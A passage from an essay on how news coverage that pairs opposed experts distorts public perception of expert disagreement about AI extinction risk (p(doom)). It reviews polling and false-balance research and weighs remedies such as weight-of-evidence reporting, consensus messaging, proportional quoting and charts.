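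People look less extreme when they write a number instead. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, which reports on a 2023 poll, estimates that the median American answer was 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent, with around 13 percent of people choosing exactly 0. The median was three times the researchers' median that year, but at least half the public was far below 50 percent, so most Americans had evidently not averaged the two ends of the debate in 2023, when they had heard less of the debate.

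None of these questions measures what the public thinks researchers believe, and no published poll appears to have done so. The closest is another question in the Politico poll, where about half of the respondents said that the AI leaders who issue warnings genuinely believe them. But a respondent could think Amodei is sincere and also think that nearly every researcher disagrees with him. The Reuters poll found that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but it didn't measure what they concluded from it about researchers.

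### Ways of reporting disagreement that researchers have tested

The best-studied remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting. The reporter still quotes both sides, but also says where most experts stand. Koehler notes that the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR both recommended something like it. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that it could remove some of the uncertainty that lopsided disputes create in readers. Researchers at Northwestern University had a similar result with climate change. In *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the university reports that people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broader expert consensus.

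Koehler's results limit how much we can expect from reporting the weight of expert opinion in numbers. His participants saw exact numbers, better information than almost any news story provides, and opposed comments still made experts seem more divided. Changing how the numbers are presented may help. In a vaccine experiment he cites, by Dixon, McKeever and colleagues, such numbers did more to offset false balance when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

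Another approach is to leave out the opposing comment and tell people how many experts agree. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* compared 163 people who read messages about the consensus on vaccine safety with a control group of 43 who didn't. Those who read the messages rated agreement among scientists at 89.8 on average, compared with 83.9 in the control group, and were less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found in two preregistered experiments that such messages raised support for AI research by making people think scientists agreed more. That is the closest such work to p(doom), but it concerns AI for good causes, and a message that works by reporting agreement is of little use for a question on which researchers disagree.

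Expert opinion on p(doom) is spread out, so a reporter would have to describe the spread. A reporter could accurately say, "About half of the researchers who answered a survey in December 2024 put the risk at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter put it at 1 percent or less." Someone introducing a guest who is nearly certain of doom could add that at most one researcher in twenty agreed with the guest in the previous survey. Nobody has tested whether sentences like these would correct the impression that two opposed guests leave, and the remedies above were all for disputes in which one side was plainly larger.

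Quoting typical experts instead of extreme ones can also mislead readers, by making the experts seem more united than they are. In two of Koehler's film experiments, a third group read two middling reviews of each film. One of these experiments asked how much the critics agreed, and this group rated their agreement at 4.48, compared with 3.63 for people who saw only the counts and 2.53 for those who read opposed reviews. An article that quoted two AI researchers at 5 and 10 percent would probably have the same effect, and its readers wouldn't learn that a quarter of the field puts the risk near zero.

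Koehler suggests quoting experts in proportion to how many hold each view. He didn't test this, but he expects it to help, based on research on other kinds of judgement. For p(doom), a proportional selection would need about 20 experts to include one who is nearly certain of doom. A newspaper could print that many short answers on a page, but a talk show couldn't seat that many guests.

A chart of every expert's answer would avoid choosing which experts to feature, but Fisher and Keil found binary bias in how people read bar charts, pie charts and dot plots as well as written claims. Readers of a chart of p(doom) answers might still pick a dividing line, count the answers on each side and forget how far each answer was from the line. Marking the median and the middle half of the answers might give them something better to remember, but that is a guess.

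The easiest approach is to tell the audience that the reporter chose the two experts because they disagree, as Fridman did when he explained why he was interviewing someone with an unusually high estimate. Koehler proposes drawing attention to the selection to test his explanations. His participants already knew that one comment came from each side, but the comments still misled them, so a passing mention is unlikely to be enough.
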